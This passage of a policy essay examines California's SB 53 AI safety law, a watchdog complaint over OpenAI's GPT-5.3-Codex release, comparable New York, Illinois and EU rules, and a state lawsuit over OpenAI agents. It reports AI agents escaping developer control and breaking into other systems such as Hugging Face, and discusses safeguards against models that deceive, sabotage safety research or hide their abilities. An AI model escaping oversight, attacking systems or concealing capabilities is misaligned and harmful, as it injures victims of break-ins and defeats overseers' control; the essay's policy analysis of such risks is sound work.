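The protection is strong for those it covers. An employee who sues has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee even without the report. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in them.

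A large developer that breaks its framework, misses a report or makes a banned statement faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in that much in less than 18 minutes. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones have duties under the act but face no fine for ignoring them.

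### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law in February 2026, days after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that this was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, and that it did so because it could not rule out that rating.

The complaint relies on a clause about misalignment in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project says OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

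OpenAI replied that the clause applies only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it published with the model. It also said its tests and internal safety group had found no such autonomy, though it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect measures.

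OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters intended, but OpenAI was much more cautious about hacking skill than about autonomy. It assumed the higher cyber rating applied because it couldn't rule it out, yet it ruled out long-range autonomy based on uncertain tests. In the system card, OpenAI also credits the model with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". OpenAI may have a more demanding definition of autonomy in mind, but if so, it should have put that definition in the framework before the release.

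Nathan Calvin of Encode, which helped sponsor SB 53, said he did not find the original wording ambiguous. Encode and the Midas Project were already in conflict with OpenAI, which had subpoenaed both groups in 2025 during its litigation with Elon Musk.

The good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but it covers only statements, so it would not excuse a failure to comply. A court would have to decide what the framework meant on release day.

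The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and no finding or fine over the model is publicly known. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had followed the same safeguard requirement.

### Does it pay to promise less?

Suppose one company promises 20 safety tests for each model and completes 19, while another promises two and completes both. Only the first has broken SB 53, even though it ran far more tests. A sensible lawyer would advise it to promise fewer next time. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little, since a company can adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

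The 30-day rule adds to the problem because, read literally, it lets a company weaken its framework, release a model under the new version the next day and publish the change four weeks later. The report due at release would limit this, because it must summarise what the company did to fulfil the framework.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. So when it dropped its general duty to pause in version 3.0 of the scaling policy, it was changing a document it had not offered as its legal plan. This looks like the behaviour the objection predicts. But an attorney general could argue that the scaling policy also meets the law's definition of a framework, and the ban on misleading statements covers what Anthropic says about managing catastrophic risk in any document.

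It is harder to show that the law caused companies to weaken their promises. OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened theirs months before SB 53 passed, and Holden Karnofsky was already pushing for Anthropic's rewrite by then. Competition explains all three changes at least as well as the law does.

Some evidence, however, suggests that companies are willing to write more when a rule prescribes part of the content. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework lists the same four risks that the European Union's code of practice tells developers to assess. One of them, harmful manipulation, is not among the three areas in which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models.

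Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way to collect evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. The law lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives officials the means to check their claims. The report also concedes that California needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller information on serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but also have a stake in it.

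This is a good defence of SB 53 as a first law. A company can no longer drop a safeguard from its legal framework without disclosing the change and giving a reason, which makes retreats easier to see. But the law does little to stop a company that is willing to explain itself. The checking is also weaker than the report's title suggests, because no auditor routinely inspects whether a company followed its framework.

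### What New York, Illinois and the EU add

New York and Illinois have enacted laws that, like California's, emphasize transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which check whether a company follows its plan but can't make a weak plan stricter. The Midas Project could not examine the autonomy tests behind OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex decision, but an auditor with access to the company's records could have.

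The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever their own safety plans promise, so a company can't escape the duty by writing a shorter plan. The act's code of practice sets out one way to comply, including outside evaluation in many cases. Meta refused to sign the code, but the act still applies to the company.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, powers that SB 53 does not give California. However, a recall would accomplish little for an open-weight model.

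### California's suit over OpenAI's agents

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first a state has brought over the cyberattacks, and reports that several other attorneys general are investigating breaches involving OpenAI's models.

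Bonta relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. Both legal doctrines are much older than SB 53, and neither requires anyone to have died or a company to have published a framework.

In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls while deliberately removing protections during tests. He says the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and failed to follow its own internal policies. He also writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. But in OpenAI's published timeline, one of the company's own alerts led it to the agents.

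OpenAI gave Bonta's office the figure of more than 80 losses of control. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and Bonta says OpenAI won't provide the details that would show which. His office served an investigative subpoena in the autumn and complains that it received mostly published material and redacted messages.

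Bonta wants a court order to make OpenAI's testing safe, repayment of any unlawful gains, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two named defendants would together owe $400,000 for eighty incidents, but $5 billion if the court counted a million customers who had each read a misleading statement. An old consumer law could therefore expose a company to a far larger penalty than SB 53 does, if the state can prove deception on that scale.

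CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. That objection has some basis, since Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins of its own, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misled people about its controls. OpenAI also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and a judge could check that against what the company sent in reply to the subpoena.

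No court has ruled on the allegations. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that the office is also building its own technical expertise through a new AI oversight programme.

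A federal law could change what states can do. Reuters reports that some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, while some Republicans and much of the industry want the federal government to take over AI regulation from the states. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Bonta opposes giving Congress exclusive authority because it has repeatedly failed to agree on rules for data protection and AI.

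### What companies ask for and what they oppose

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. This monitoring would cover break-ins that injure nobody, which the law's current definition of an incident mostly excludes. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

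Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, points out that OpenAI had opposed the law. Legislators introduced SB 53 in 2025, although Engadget dates OpenAI's opposition to 2024. The bill OpenAI opposed in 2024 was SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. In 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements.

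OpenAI had already expanded its monitoring before it proposed making monitoring compulsory, so the requirement might burden its rivals more. But OpenAI is currently free to relax its monitoring, and under the requirement the state could stop it from doing so. OpenAI therefore probably wasn't trying only to burden its competitors.

Anthropic has been more supportive of regulation, though not uniformly. It asked legislators to remove parts of SB 1047, including the power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred, and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, after legislators had dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

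New York followed a similar course. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. After the industry objected, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and reduced the fines. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the revised bill while asking for a federal standard.

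The companies and their leaders have also funded opposite sides in elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The group opposes a patchwork of state rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta has funded its own political groups to back candidates friendly to the industry.

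Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI can fairly say his donations are not company policy. But he also signed the White House Accord on OpenAI's behalf, so legislators have reason to ask whether his donations or the accord better represents what the company wants. Anthropic's donation fits its public position more closely, though Anthropic made it in the same month that it gave up its general duty to pause.
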